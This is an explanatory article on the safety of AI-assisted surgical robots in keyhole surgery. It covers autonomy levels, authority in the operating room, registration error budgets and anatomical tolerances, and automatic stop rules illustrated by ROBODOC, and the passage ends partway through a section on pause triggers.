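# Safety of AI-assisted robots in minimally invasive surgery: position tolerances, stopping on deviation, and authority in the operating room

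## How AI assists keyhole surgery and why position matters

Minimally invasive surgery, or keyhole surgery, means operating through openings too small for a hand. In the abdomen, where it is called laparoscopy, surgeons make a few cuts of 0.5 to 1.5 cm, inflate the belly with carbon dioxide to make room, and pass in a camera and long, thin instruments. Other keyhole procedures reach their target through a blood vessel, the airways or a needle track. Surgeons aim to injure less healthy tissue on the way in, so that patients recover sooner. In a growing share of these operations, the team uses a surgical assist robot, a machine that holds, guides, limits or moves the instruments or the camera under a surgeon's responsibility. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to supply some of the information that these machines and their users rely on.

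Operating through small openings makes instruments harder to control and limits what the surgeon can feel and see. A laparoscopic instrument pivots where it crosses the body wall, so the tip goes left when the handle goes right, and the same hand movement sweeps the tip further the deeper the instrument sits. A robot must also move the instrument around that pivot, or its arm will lever against the abdominal wall. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes rigid instruments that return very little sensation, which leaves surgeons to judge largely by eye how hard they are pulling on a liver or a loop of bowel. The camera shows only the surfaces in front of it, so surgeons cannot see an artery a few millimetres behind the surface or an instrument shaft pressing on something outside the picture. They therefore work partly from knowledge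 of where things ought to be. Software can add to that knowledge, but it can do harm if it is wrong about position.

### Four kinds of assistance

The word "robotic" covers machines that do very different things, and the useful way to sort them is by what moves the instrument.

A navigation display shows the instrument's position, or a route, on the patient's scan, much as a satnav shows a car on a map. It does not move the instrument. Ion, a robot that carries a thin flexible tube into the lungs, includes such a display. Its software maps a route through the branching airways and shows it to the clinician, who steers the tube.

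In other robotic systems, the surgeon sits at a console away from the operating table and moves a pair of hand controls, and arms at the table reproduce those movements inside the patient, often at a smaller scale. The da Vinci system is the best known. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) point out in *Surgery 4.0* that most of what people call robotic surgery is remote manipulation of this kind. The robot's own estimate of position matters less here than one might expect. If an arm is a couple of millimetres from where its sensors place it, the surgeon sees the tip on the screen and corrects its position, probably without noticing.

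Other robots limit movement. The surgeon still moves the tool, but software makes the arm resist or block any movement across a virtual boundary into a protected region. A fourth kind carries out a step by itself under supervised autonomy, meaning that a person approves the step, watches it and can stop it. Dental implant robots illustrate both kinds, although drilling a jawbone is not keyhole surgery. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a review from July 2026, describes machines in which the dentist holds the handpiece throughout while the arm steadies and constrains it, and others that drill the planned hole themselves under the dentist's supervision. Some of the self-drilling machines need the dentist to bring the arm to the mouth first, and others move there unaided.

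One robot can combine several of these functions, but they depend to different degrees on the spatial model, which is the system's estimate of where the instruments, the anatomy and the plan lie relative to one another. When a surgeon drives the robot by hand, the surgeon constantly corrects the model by eye. A misplaced virtual boundary gives the surgeon false reassurance, and a robot that cuts by itself will cut at the target position in the model, even if that position is wrong.

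### From the scan to the cut

The steps leading to such a cut are easiest to follow in bone, for example in a knee replacement with TSolution One, a bone-milling robot. This is open surgery, but the steps follow the same order wherever a robot follows a plan.

Planning starts with a scan of the patient's knee. Software identifies the bone in the images and builds a three-dimensional model of the knee. The planning software then uses the model to design the procedure, including which bone to remove, at what angles, and for which implant. The surgeon checks the result, changes it if necessary, and approves it. This preoperative plan generally contains targets, paths and forbidden regions.

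Registration aligns the surgical plan, which is still in the scanner's coordinates, with the patient's current position. Typically, the surgeon touches a tracked probe to several points on the exposed bone, and software finds the rotation and shift that best fit the scanned surface to those points. The fit is never perfect. Target registration error is the distance between where registration places a point of surgical interest and where that point actually is, and it carries over into every later movement.

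The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool to make sure that the system works properly, according to *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024). *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Rivero-Moreno, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) notes that the robot cannot tell one tissue from another and simply executes the scheduled cuts. If the leg shifts after registration and no sensor detects the shift, the robot continues cutting where the bone used to be. Such a shift is a deviation, meaning a departure of the instrument, the anatomy or the course of the operation from the plan.

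Machine learning can enter at every one of these steps:

- Labelling: models outline organs and vessels on a scan, for instance the veins of the liver before a surgeon removes part of it, or mark structures in the live camera picture.
- Registration and tracking: models help to match scan to patient, and follow instruments through the video.
- Planning: models recognise which stage the operation has reached, or mark safer and more dangerous zones for cutting.
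- Moving: models steer the camera or, in the laboratory, the instruments.

Soft tissue is harder for these models to handle than bone. A femur has the same shape on the operating table as it had in the scanner, but a liver changes shape because the gas pushes on it, breathing moves it, and the surgeon lifts and cuts it. Yang and colleagues point out that orthopedic robots can rely on rigid anatomy and optical trackers, whereas in laparoscopy the main sensor is the camera, so the software has to rebuild a changing three-dimensional scene from video.

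It is uncertain how well AI can recognise instruments and anatomy outside the hospital where it was trained. Pescio, Marzola and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, report a platform that recognised instruments across five laparoscopic procedures in several hospitals. They also cite studies in which models trained at a single site performed worse with other hospitals' equipment and patients. Some anatomy models could miss structures partly hidden by tissue, which is when a surgeon would most want help. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) attributes much of the problem to training data, which often comes from only dozens of operations.

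### Levels of autonomy

The usual scale for a surgical robot's autonomy has six levels, modelled on those for self-driving cars. It comes from *Medical robotics*, a 2017 editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues. Lee and colleagues later applied a version of it to the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. They screened 37,981 database records and found 49 distinct robots up to December 2023.

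| Level | What the 2017 scale means by it | US-cleared robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands, as in remote manipulation | No separate category; these robots count as level 1 |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon has continuous control, with mechanical guidance such as a virtual boundary | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, the robot performs it, the surgeon monitors | 4 (8%) |
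| 3, conditional autonomy | The system generates a strategy, and a person selects or approves it | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation with no human | 0 |

The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for safety. Up to level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously and can correct a wrong movement as it happens. Control becomes discrete from level 2, where a person approves an action, the robot performs it, and the person has to notice any problem and interrupt.

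The seven robots at levels 2 and 3 do very different jobs. The three at level 3 are a prostate biopsy robot that proposes a needle plan and then positions the needle guide, a hair transplant robot, and TSolution One. The four at level 2 are a robot that steers catheters through blood vessels, one that removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a mapped contour, a hand-held knee tool that compensates for the surgeon's hand movements, and Senhance. Only Senhance is designed for laparoscopy in the abdomen, and it automates only the camera's movement. So the fact that 14% of cleared robots have some autonomy doesn't mean that robots are dissecting around bile ducts on their own.

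A robot can be autonomous without using AI. Most of these robots use closed-loop control, in which sensors measure the position and a program without machine learning corrects it toward a preset target. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA records of two robots, where it helped with registration, camera control and measurement. The manufacturers of three more advertised it on their websites, although the FDA summaries did not mention it. Of the 49 robots, 19 came with clinical test data, including all three at level 3 but only 13 of the 42 at level 1.

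Only one researcher did the screening for the count, which weighs all models equally, so a robot in thousands of hospitals counts as much as one in a handful. The count also stops in 2023. There does not seem to be a more recent comparable one; *The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, still cites the 2015–2023 figures.

Experts disagree about what the levels of autonomy mean. Pescio and colleagues put most commercial systems at level 0, while Gumbs and colleagues put remote manipulation at level 1. Robotic bone milling is level 3 for Lee and colleagues and level 4 for Gumbs and colleagues, who argue that surgery accepted autonomous machines years ago without calling them autonomous. Since 2015, the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", on the view that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That view is hard to reconcile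 with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. The levels are therefore rough labels, and Lee and colleagues themselves say that risk depends on the procedure. It is usually more informative to ask what a person has to approve and how often.

### What hospitals use in late 2026

Surgeons drive most of the robots in hospitals by hand. Intuitive (2026), which makes da Vinci and Ion, reported 12,094 da Vinci systems and 1,152 Ion systems in place worldwide on 30 September. It also reported that da Vinci procedures rose about 14% from the same quarter a year earlier. Competitors are adding machines of the same type. Medtronic (2026) reported that the FDA cleared its Hugo robot in November for general surgery, including gallbladder removal and hernia repair.

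Some newer features address old weaknesses of keyhole surgery, while the surgeon still controls every instrument. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that in September Intuitive announced European clearance for da Vinci 5 instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces through the controls.

Robots that perform soft-tissue steps by themselves remain experimental, even those with striking results, such as SRT-H, a learning-based robot from Johns Hopkins University that worked on gallbladders outside the body. Regulators are preparing for more autonomy. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the FDA published the guidance in September 2026 and scheduled a workshop on autonomous and remote functions for 2–3 December.

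### Who is in the room

Arrangements differ between hospitals, but a typical robotic operation divides control among at least five people.

The surgeon at the console controls the instruments, the camera and the cutting energy, but cannot touch the patient. A bedside assistant, often a trainee or another surgeon, stands at the table, changes instruments and watches the arms from outside. The scrub nurse manages the sterile instruments. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area, fetches equipment and deals with the robot's power and cables. The anesthesiologist controls breathing, blood pressure and muscle relaxation, and can see trouble on the monitors before anything shows in the camera image. A manufacturer's representative may also be present, who knows the machine but has no clinical authority.

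While the robot is docked, with its arms attached to ports in the patient, these areas of control overlap. With most systems, an anesthesiologist who needs to tilt the table or reach the patient's chest must ask the surgeon to stop and the assistant to undock the arms. If the muscle relaxant wears off and the patient coughs, the patient's body moves against instruments that do not give way.

By convention, the surgeon makes the decisions in an operation. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, gives surgeons primary authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeover. *Evolving surgical teams* adds that the anesthesiologist is sometimes ultimately responsible. Surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker, it notes, have at times ignored colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results. It also warns that AI could blur who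 is in charge, because a model's recommendation carries some authority that doesn't belong to anyone in the room.

### Three requirements

Safe use of these machines comes down to a tolerance, a pause rule and clear authority.

A tolerance is the largest position error that the team accepts for a given step near a given structure. To test whether a robot stays within it, engineers can drill into a phantom, a physical stand-in for the patient, then scan it and measure the gap between the planned hole and the real one. They can repeat this as many times as they like. Measurements in patients are harder to get, and they matter more where tissue moves.

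A pause rule is a condition that makes the robot stop in a safe state, such as holding still with the cutting energy off, and wait for a person. Good average accuracy is little evidence that the rule works, because the rule exists for operations in which something has gone wrong. A run of uneventful operations is also little evidence. If a dangerous deviation happens once in 1,000 cases, a series of 100 patients has about a 90% chance of containing none. Engineers have to work out on paper what could fail and which sensor would detect it, then cause those failures on purpose in the laboratory or in animals. They also have to count false alarms, because users learn to override a robot that stops every few minutes.

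Authority means that the people in the operating room know who may approve a step, halt the robot and let it resume. *The robotic PIANO* calls for each automated function to have a handover plan, override rights and a named supervisor. This is sensible, but a document cannot show how people behave. Supervisors are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. A nurse who sees an arm pressing on the patient may not feel entitled to call a stop. Evidence about such behavior has to come from experiments with surgeons, observation of real teams and reports of injuries.

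## How a position tolerance is calculated

To justify a tolerance such as 2 mm, engineers need to know how far an instrument can stray before it injures something, which depends on the anatomy, and how far it is likely to stray. They estimate the likely error with an error budget, which lists each source of position error and its size. The tolerance is defensible if errors of the expected size would almost never move the instrument far enough to cause injury.

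Many tolerances in use have a weaker basis than this. *Robotic assistance for skull base biopsy* (September 2025) found no standard for position accuracy in routine practice and noted that surgeons set the threshold case by case. In brain surgery, planning software typically puts a 2–3 mm margin around the path or the structures to avoid. Frisken, Luo and colleagues call such margins "somewhat arbitrary" in *Incorporating Uncertainty Into Path Planning for Minimally Invasive Robotic Neurosurgery* (2022).

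### Where the error comes from

The first error in the budget comes from the scan. A scanner divides the body into small blocks called voxels, and nobody can locate the edge of a thin nerve much more precisely than the width of a voxel. The radiologist or machine learning model that outlines the nerve also adds some error.

Many systems then align the scan with the patient using fiducial markers, small screws or stickers that show up on the scan and that a surgeon can touch with a tracked probe. Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's recorded position and its true one. It is usually small for a screw in bone, but soft organs often have no such markers. In the animal trials of *The effect of intraoperative imaging on surgical navigation for laparoscopic liver resection*, surgeons burned marks onto the liver, touched them with an instrument, and then had to find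 the same spots on a featureless computer model of the organ while watching the video. Their misjudgments added to the localization error.

Registration turns the marker errors into an error at the target, whose size depends heavily on where the markers are. Continuously tracking the tool and the patient adds more error. Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, put the error of optical trackers along the camera's line of sight at about three times the error across it.

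A tracker usually sees only the handle of a tool, so software calculates the tip's position from a stored length and angle, which is called tool calibration. A 1° error in the angle misplaces the tip of a 200 mm instrument by 3.5 mm. The robot's arm and the drill also flex under load, which moves the tip away from the position calculated from the joint sensors. The tissue can also move after registration.

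Published accuracy figures often cover only part of this chain. *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a spine navigation study from October 2026, measured target error between points on the marker frame, so its result excludes errors from probe contact and tip calibration. This is a fair way to compare two registration methods, but a hospital couldn't use the result as the error of the whole system.

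### Predicting the error at the target

For markers on rigid anatomy, there is a formula. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, derived an approximate expression for the mean squared target registration error (TRE). MPHY0026's *Registration Metrics*, a page from a University College London course, gives it in this form:

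mean TRE² ≈ (FLE² / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

FLE² is the mean squared localization error of a marker, and N is the number of markers. The numbers 1 to 3 refer to three perpendicular axes through the center of the group of markers, called its principal axes. For each axis, d is the distance from the axis to the target, and f is the root mean square distance from the axis to the markers. (The root mean square, or RMS, is the square root of the average squared distance. It gives large errors extra weight.)

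The formula has two parts because registration can go wrong in two ways. It can shift the whole scan, an error that averaging over more markers reduces, which gives FLE²/N. It can also rotate the scan slightly, which moves points farther from the axis more, so the error grows with d. Markers that are farther apart determine the rotation more accurately, so the error falls as f grows.

With four markers, each with a localization error of 1 mm, the predicted error at the center of the group is 0.50 mm, because all the distances d are zero. If the target is as far from each axis as the markers typically are, each ratio is 1, the sum is 3, and the error is 0.71 mm. At twice that distance, with the same markers and tracker, the sum is 12 and the error is 1.12 mm. It therefore helps to place markers all around the target. A row of markers works poorly because f is nearly zero for the axis along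 the row, which makes the predicted error very large.

The formula assumes that the anatomy is rigid and that marker errors are random, independent, of equal size at every marker and equally likely in every direction. Later papers loosened these assumptions. *Extension of target registration error theory to the composition of transforms* (2002) covers a probe that the system measures relative to a second tracked object fixed to the patient, and includes the errors in locating both. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2010), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, allow the marker error to differ by marker and by direction. West and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *Point-based rigid registration*, tested the theory against clinical data and concluded that it has practical use.

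### Why a good fit can mislead

Navigation systems usually show the surgeon a different number. Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the RMS distance that remains between the markers on the patient and the markers on the scan once software has found the best alignment. Its expected size is:

mean FRE² ≈ (1 − 2/N) × FLE²

The factor comes from the ratio of adjustable values to marker coordinates. N markers have 3N coordinates, and the software can adjust six values, three for the shift and three for the rotation. The fit therefore removes 6/(3N) of the squared error, and the rest can still be measured.

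With four markers and 1 mm of localization error, the expected fit error is 0.71 mm, which matches the target error in the example above only by coincidence. With eight markers in a similar layout, the fit error shown on the screen rises to 0.87 mm, even though the target error falls to 0.50 mm and the guidance is therefore more accurate.

*Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proved that, for a given system with a given level of normally distributed marker error, every measure of how well the markers fit is statistically independent of the target error, to a first approximation. Simulations without the approximation also showed no correlation. So if one patient's fit error is 0.4 mm and the next patient's is 0.9 mm on the same system, the surgeon has no reason to trust the guidance more in the first patient.

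The fit absorbs the part of the marker errors that looks like a shift or a rotation, which is the part that misplaces the target. The display shows only the remaining error. In the extreme case, every marker position is wrong by 1 mm in the same direction. The software shifts the scan by 1 mm, so the markers fit perfectly but the target is 1 mm off.

*Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants* reached the same conclusion for realistic types of marker error, regardless of the target's position or the number of markers. Fitzpatrick and colleagues had already found in 1998 that accuracy is generally worst near the markers that line up best. The problem also occurs without markers. In a 2010 overview, Fitzpatrick showed that stereotactic frames and surface matching also work by registering points, so their errors follow similar patterns.

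Fitzpatrick advised surgeons to stop taking a good fit as a sign of accuracy in an individual patient. The advice has been hard to follow, partly because, as *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* points out, fit error is the only accuracy indicator available during registration. A very large fit error does suggest a serious problem, such as a marker knocked loose, and *Automated fiducial marker detection and localization in volumetric computed tomography images* accepts fit error as a check that registration is working at all. Engineers can also use the average fit error over many patients to estimate FLE, which they can then put into the target formula.

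A better display would show the predicted error at the target. When Thompson and colleagues ran 205 simulated registrations, the actual target error was not significantly related to the fit error, but it was related to the formula's prediction, which accounts for the marker layout and the target's position. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a screen that shows this predicted error as ellipses around the instrument tip and the target. Each ellipse marks the region where the true position should lie 95% of the time. Surgeons can also touch a landmark near the target that the software did not use for registration, and see where the system places it. MPHY0026 notes that this is sometimes impossible for points on internal organs. In that case, teams should report the fit error as fit error, not as the system's accuracy.

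### Adding up the budget

Registration is only one source of error. Suppose it contributes a target error of 0.71 mm, as above, and engineers have measured three other errors.

| Source of error | RMS error | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| Registration, at the target | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm² |
| Tracking | 0.5 mm | 0.25 mm² |
| Tool calibration and arm flexing | 0.5 mm | 0.25 mm² |
| Tissue movement after registration | 1.0 mm | 1.00 mm² |
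| Total | 1.41 mm | 2.00 mm² |

Independent errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel, so the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The largest error contributes most to the total. Halving the tracking error would lower the total only to 1.35 mm, while halving the tissue movement would lower it to 1.12 mm. The more precise tracker that a manufacturer advertises may therefore reduce the total error very little.

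A team can't use 1.41 mm as its tolerance, because the error would exceed it in about 39% of cases. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and are equal in all directions, the error along each of the three directions is 1.41/√3, or 0.82 mm. According to statistical tables, the radius that holds 95% of such errors is 2.80 times 0.82 mm, or about 2.3 mm, and the radius that holds 99.9% is 4.03 times 0.82 mm, or about 3.3 mm.

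Whether 2 mm is good enough also depends on which directions of error are dangerous. If an error of more than 2 mm in any direction causes harm, this system would cause harm in about 11% of cases. If the tool moves along a round corridor, so that only sideways errors matter, the figure is 5%. If only a nerve on one side is at risk, it is 0.7%. A robot described only as accurate to 2 mm could have any of these rates of harm.

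### When errors are biased or linked

These calculations assume that errors are random and unrelated. A bent drill bit causes the same error every time, and adding markers does not reduce it. If the bend places the tip 1 mm closer to the nerve than the system calculates, the chance of passing the 2 mm limit on that side rises from 0.7% to 11%.

The display may not show the problem either. Thompson and colleagues added the same random offset to every marker in a simulated registration, as a badly calibrated pointer would, and repeated this about 200 times. The average target error rose, but the fit error stayed about the same.

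Linked errors are dangerous because they no longer partly cancel each other out. If one cause, such as heat that distorts both the arm and the tracker's mount, pushed all four errors in the table the same way every time, their sizes would add directly. The total would be 2.71 mm instead of 1.41 mm, and the 95% radius would grow from 2.3 mm to 4.4 mm. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the result depends on the errors being independent. Engineers can look for links by testing the whole chain together, because tests of each part alone will miss them.

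The 99.9% radius deserves particular suspicion because it assumes that errors still follow the bell curve far from the center, where few teams have any data. *High-precision universality?*, a September 2026 study of a knee robot on model bones, set a safe zone of ±1 mm beforehand, and all 40 cases stayed within it. This is a good result, but at the usual 95% confidence level it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%.

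### From anatomy to a tolerance

The pedicle screw is the classic example of a tolerance set by anatomy. A pedicle is a short bridge of bone on each side of a vertebra, with the spinal canal on its inner side and nerve roots above and below. Surgeons drive screws through it to anchor rods that hold the spine steady. If a pedicle is 7 mm wide and the screw is 5 mm thick, a centered screw has 1 mm to spare on each side. If the narrow part of the pedicle is 10 mm long, tilting the screw by 5° reduces the room for sideways error to about half a millimetre.

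Rampersaud, Simon and Foley did this calculation along the spine in *Accuracy requirements for image-guided spinal pedicle screw placement* (2001). The largest error that kept the screw inside the bone ranged from 3.8 mm or 12.7° in the lowest lumbar vertebra to zero in the fifth thoracic vertebra, where the screw filled the pedicle. So the right tolerance can change from one vertebra to the next within a single operation. With the error budget in the table, about one screw in nine would break through the inner wall where the surgeon had 1 mm to spare, but almost none would in the lowest lumbar vertebra.

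Pedicle walls also allow more error than some other structures. The tolerance is tighter in surgery for cochlear implants, which restore some hearing through an electrode in the inner ear. Surgeons usually reach the inner ear by removing a good deal of bone behind the ear. A robot can drill a narrow tunnel instead, but the tunnel must pass through the facial recess, a gap between the nerve that moves the face and the chorda tympani, a smaller nerve that carries taste.

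Caversaccio, Wimmer and colleagues (2019), in *Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation*, required this gap to be at least 2.5 mm wide: 1.8 mm for the drill, 0.4 mm of clearance from the facial nerve and 0.3 mm from the chorda tympani. The facial nerve gets the larger clearance because injuring it would do more harm. The team measured the recess in 29 patients, and only 18 had enough room to be eligible for the operation.

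In *Image-Based Planning of Minimally Traumatic Inner Ear Access for Robotic Cochlear Implantation*, Mueller, Hermann and colleagues (2021) used the same two clearances and added one of 0.2 mm for structures inside the cochlea. They judged 0.2 mm adequate because the robot's reported error averaged 0.15 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.08 mm. Those figures match Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of about 0.12 mm in each sideways direction. On that assumption, the drill would use up a 0.4 mm clearance toward a given structure about once in 2,400 operations, a 0.3 mm clearance about once in 160, and a 0.2 mm clearance about once in 20. The 0.2 mm clearance therefore doesn't look adequate, although Mueller and colleagues also told the planning software to prefer paths with more room than the minimum.

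Even the 0.4 mm figure may need caution. Caversaccio and colleagues studied nine patients, eight of whom had a usable scan during the operation. In those eight, the measured distance to the facial nerve differed from the planned distance by an RMS of 0.23 mm. With errors that large, the drill would come at least 0.4 mm closer to the nerve than planned in about one in 25 operations. This is a rough estimate from very few patients, and some of the difference may be measurement error, since the scanner's voxels were 0.3 mm wide.

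The team supplemented the calculation with a scan partway through drilling. The plans left between 0.49 and 0.73 mm beside the nerve, and the robot stopped 3 mm short of it so that the team could check the tunnel's direction. In one patient the plan allowed 0.51 mm but the scan showed 0.22 mm, so the surgeon switched to the conventional operation. In another the tunnel was further off course, by 0.34 mm, but away from the nerve, so the clearance grew from 0.50 to 0.84 mm. An average accuracy figure reflects the size of errors but not their direction, so by that measure the second tunnel was worse.

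By contrast, *Image-guided cochlear access by non-invasive registration* reports a robot that drilled eight tunnels in cadavers without bone screws, with a mean error of 0.67 mm at the target. The drill never damaged the facial nerve, but it damaged the chorda tympani in one case and the ear canal in two. This damage is unsurprising, because the mean error was about twice the clearance that the other teams allowed.

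Virtual boundaries need the same allowance. If the registration can be wrong by half a millimetre, a boundary drawn exactly at the edge of the spinal canal will sometimes let the tool in. In *MINARO DRS*, a 2024 test of a robot for removing bone from vertebrae, the largest registration error was 0.59 mm, so the researchers shrank the region in which the robot allowed milling and added a buffer. The distance a tool travels after a stop command must also be subtracted from the available room.

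### Risk volumes

Surgeons sometimes want a margin of the same thickness on every side of a structure. In *Application of a rapid and accurate safe-margin volume generation method*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) expand the outline of a bone tumor evenly in all directions to show how much bone to remove. But uncertainty about position is rarely uniform. The registration formula alone implies that the margin around a nerve should be thicker where the nerve runs far from the markers.

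Frisken and colleagues propose replacing the margin with a risk volume, a three-dimensional map that gives each voxel a level of danger. They combine two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about where a structure's outline lies, because software may identify the edge of an artery on the scan with less certainty than its middle. The second comes from brain shift, the movement of the brain during surgery, for example as fluid drains after the surgeon opens the skull.

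A simplified case shows why uncertainty in the scan and movement of the brain should be considered together. Suppose that, on the scan, one voxel has a 90% chance of containing artery, the next has 30%, and the one after that has none. Suppose also that the brain is equally likely to stay put or to move one voxel toward the empty side. The middle voxel now has a 60% chance of containing artery, the average of 30% and 90%. The last voxel, which a planner with only the scan would have called safe, now has a 15% chance.

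Software can then compare paths by adding up the danger along each one. Shamir, Tamir and colleagues (2010) did an earlier version of this for straight tools in keyhole brain surgery, combining uncertainty about where the tool would go with its nearness to critical structures. They colored the surface of the head by risk so that the neurosurgeon could pick an entry point. *An Augmented Reality-Based Navigation System for Stereotactic Brain Biopsy* (2026) criticizes one such map because it scores each voxel only by its nearest risky structure, and so can underrate the risk at a spot squeezed between two vessels. The paper also cites a review of brain biopsies in which most surgeon-caused bleeding came from poorly chosen paths rather than departures from the path. If that holds generally, improving the risk map could prevent more harm than making the robot's arm more accurate.

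Risk volumes have limits too. Frisken and colleagues model only the uncertainty from outlines and brain shift, though they name registration and the robot's mechanical error as further sources. They present the method as part of a planning system for epilepsy surgery, but do not show that it reduces bleeding in patients. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, although a risk volume makes that decision explicit, unlike a 2 mm margin.

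### Tissue that moves and is cut

A single fixed tolerance works fairly well for a skull with screws in it but much less well elsewhere, because the error changes with the tissue, what the surgeon has exposed, and time.

Keyhole surgery aims to keep the opening small, but exposing less of the surface can make guidance less accurate, even for rigid bone. *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible* (2026) tested a method that aligns a plan with the visible surface of the lower jaw. The median target error was 4.05 mm with the bone fully exposed, 6.10 mm with only the teeth and nearby surface exposed, and 7.10 mm with the teeth alone, where individual errors ranged from 3.32 to 12.05 mm.

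Soft tissue also changes shape, which rigid alignment cannot correct because it only shifts and rotates the image. *Prostate biopsy tracking with deformation estimation* (2011) compared rigid alignment of ultrasound images with a method that also estimated how the prostate had deformed. It tested both against small cysts and calcifications that the software had not used. For the 10% of points with the largest errors, the mean error was 3.0 mm with rigid alignment and 2.0 mm with the deformation model. However, a version of the model that used a cruder measure of image similarity did worse than rigid alignment.

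Cutting makes it even harder to match the scan to the patient, because part of the scanned anatomy is gone and the edges of the wound spring apart. *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026) addresses a common problem in cancer surgery, where a pathologist finds tumor at the edge of the removed tissue and the surgeon has to find the matching spot in the wound. The software deformed a model of the removed tissue to fit the wound. The mean error, measured using ink marks visible under ultraviolet light, was 3.72 mm for a scalp specimen and 7.63 mm for a cheek specimen. A 5 mm tolerance would have been reasonable for the scalp specimen but unworkable for the cheek specimen, even though the software was the same.

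Breathing also violates the assumption that position errors follow a bell curve. Suppose a point in the liver moves smoothly back and forth, reaching 5 mm either side of its average position. A robot that aims at the average is more than 2 mm off about three-quarters of the time, because the point moves fastest through the middle and slows near the ends. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainty in Intra-subject Non-rigid Registration* shows that the estimated position of deforming tissue can depart from a bell curve in other ways. If a vessel has probably slid to one side of a fold or the other, its average estimated position lies between the two, where the vessel almost certainly isn't, so a circle around that average is the wrong shape for a safety margin.

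For soft tissue, a tolerance needs to vary by location and to expire. *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes work on showing surgeons where in the operating field the registration can be trusted. It also reports that current robots typically carry out a plan without an independent check that the registration is still valid, and that one automated check failed in over 6% of cases even in the application its developers built it for. Until such checks improve, a robot that may work within 2 mm of a bile duct needs a new measurement each time someone pulls on the liver, cuts it or changes the gas pressure.

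## Rules that make the robot stop and report a deviation

A new measurement protects the patient only if the robot acts on a bad result. Designers have to write a pause rule in advance that specifies what to measure, what the limit is, and what the robot does when a reading passes that limit. A limit tight enough to catch every dangerous deviation will also stop the robot when nothing is wrong.

### The ROBODOC example

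Much of the published detail comes from ROBODOC, a bone-milling robot for hip and knee replacement that the University of California, Davis, and IBM began as a joint project. It was the forerunner of TSolution One. *Taming the bull*, by Taylor, Paul and colleagues, reported the start of a trial in dogs that needed new hips, and a hospital in Frankfurt later used the robot in more than 200 operations on people. *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016) lists four requirements that a surgeon set for the robot: it must never run away, it must never push too hard on the patient, the cutter must stay close to the planned cavity, and the surgeon must be able to stop the robot at any time.

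A sensor in the robot's wrist measures the force on the cutter. The robot freezes and the cutter turns off if the force exceeds about 1.5 kilograms. Both the arm and the cutter lose power if it exceeds about 3 kilograms. According to the designers' patent, *Image-directed robotic system for precise robotic surgery including redundant consistency checking* (Glassman, Hanson and colleagues), the force measurement detects a stalled cutter, soft tissue that the surgeon has not cleared away, or a change in the hardness of the bone.

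A camera tracks lights on the arm, and a separate computer uses the readings to check that the cutter is inside an allowed volume. The patent suggests a margin of 1 mm around the planned cutter positions, while Jung gives 3 mm. The volume comes from the shape of the implant, not from the file of cutting movements, so an error in that file can't change the limit. A clamp fixes the thigh bone to the robot's base, and strain gauges detect any slip between bone and clamp. If the controller fails to confirm every 16 milliseconds that it is working properly, the arm loses power. The surgeon also holds a control pendant with pause and stop buttons.

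None of the automatic monitors would detect a registration that was wrong from the start. The camera tracks the arm and the gauges measure slip, so both could show no error while the robot milled in the wrong place. The surgeon therefore had to verify the tool's position before milling began.

Stops were fairly common in practice. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements to manual operations for technical reasons. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* cites a 2011 study of 22 abandoned operations, 10 of which had reached the milling stage. In hip replacement, *Evidence for robots* cites a technical complication rate of 9.3%, which includes milling stops that forced the team to repeat registration. These figures don't separate necessary stops from needless ones,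 but because some stops came after milling had begun, surgeons need a way to finish by hand on a partly milled bone.

### What can trigger a pause

ROBODOC's monitors cover the triggers that matter most in surgery on rigid bone: an instrument off its path, shifted anatomy, and unexpected force. Robots that operate on soft tissue or use machine learning need other triggers.

Software can detect an instrument off its path by measuring the distance from the tracked tip to the planned path or volume. This reveals a faulty motor or a wrong command, but not a bent drill bit if the tracker measures only the handle's position, or an artery that has moved since the scan.

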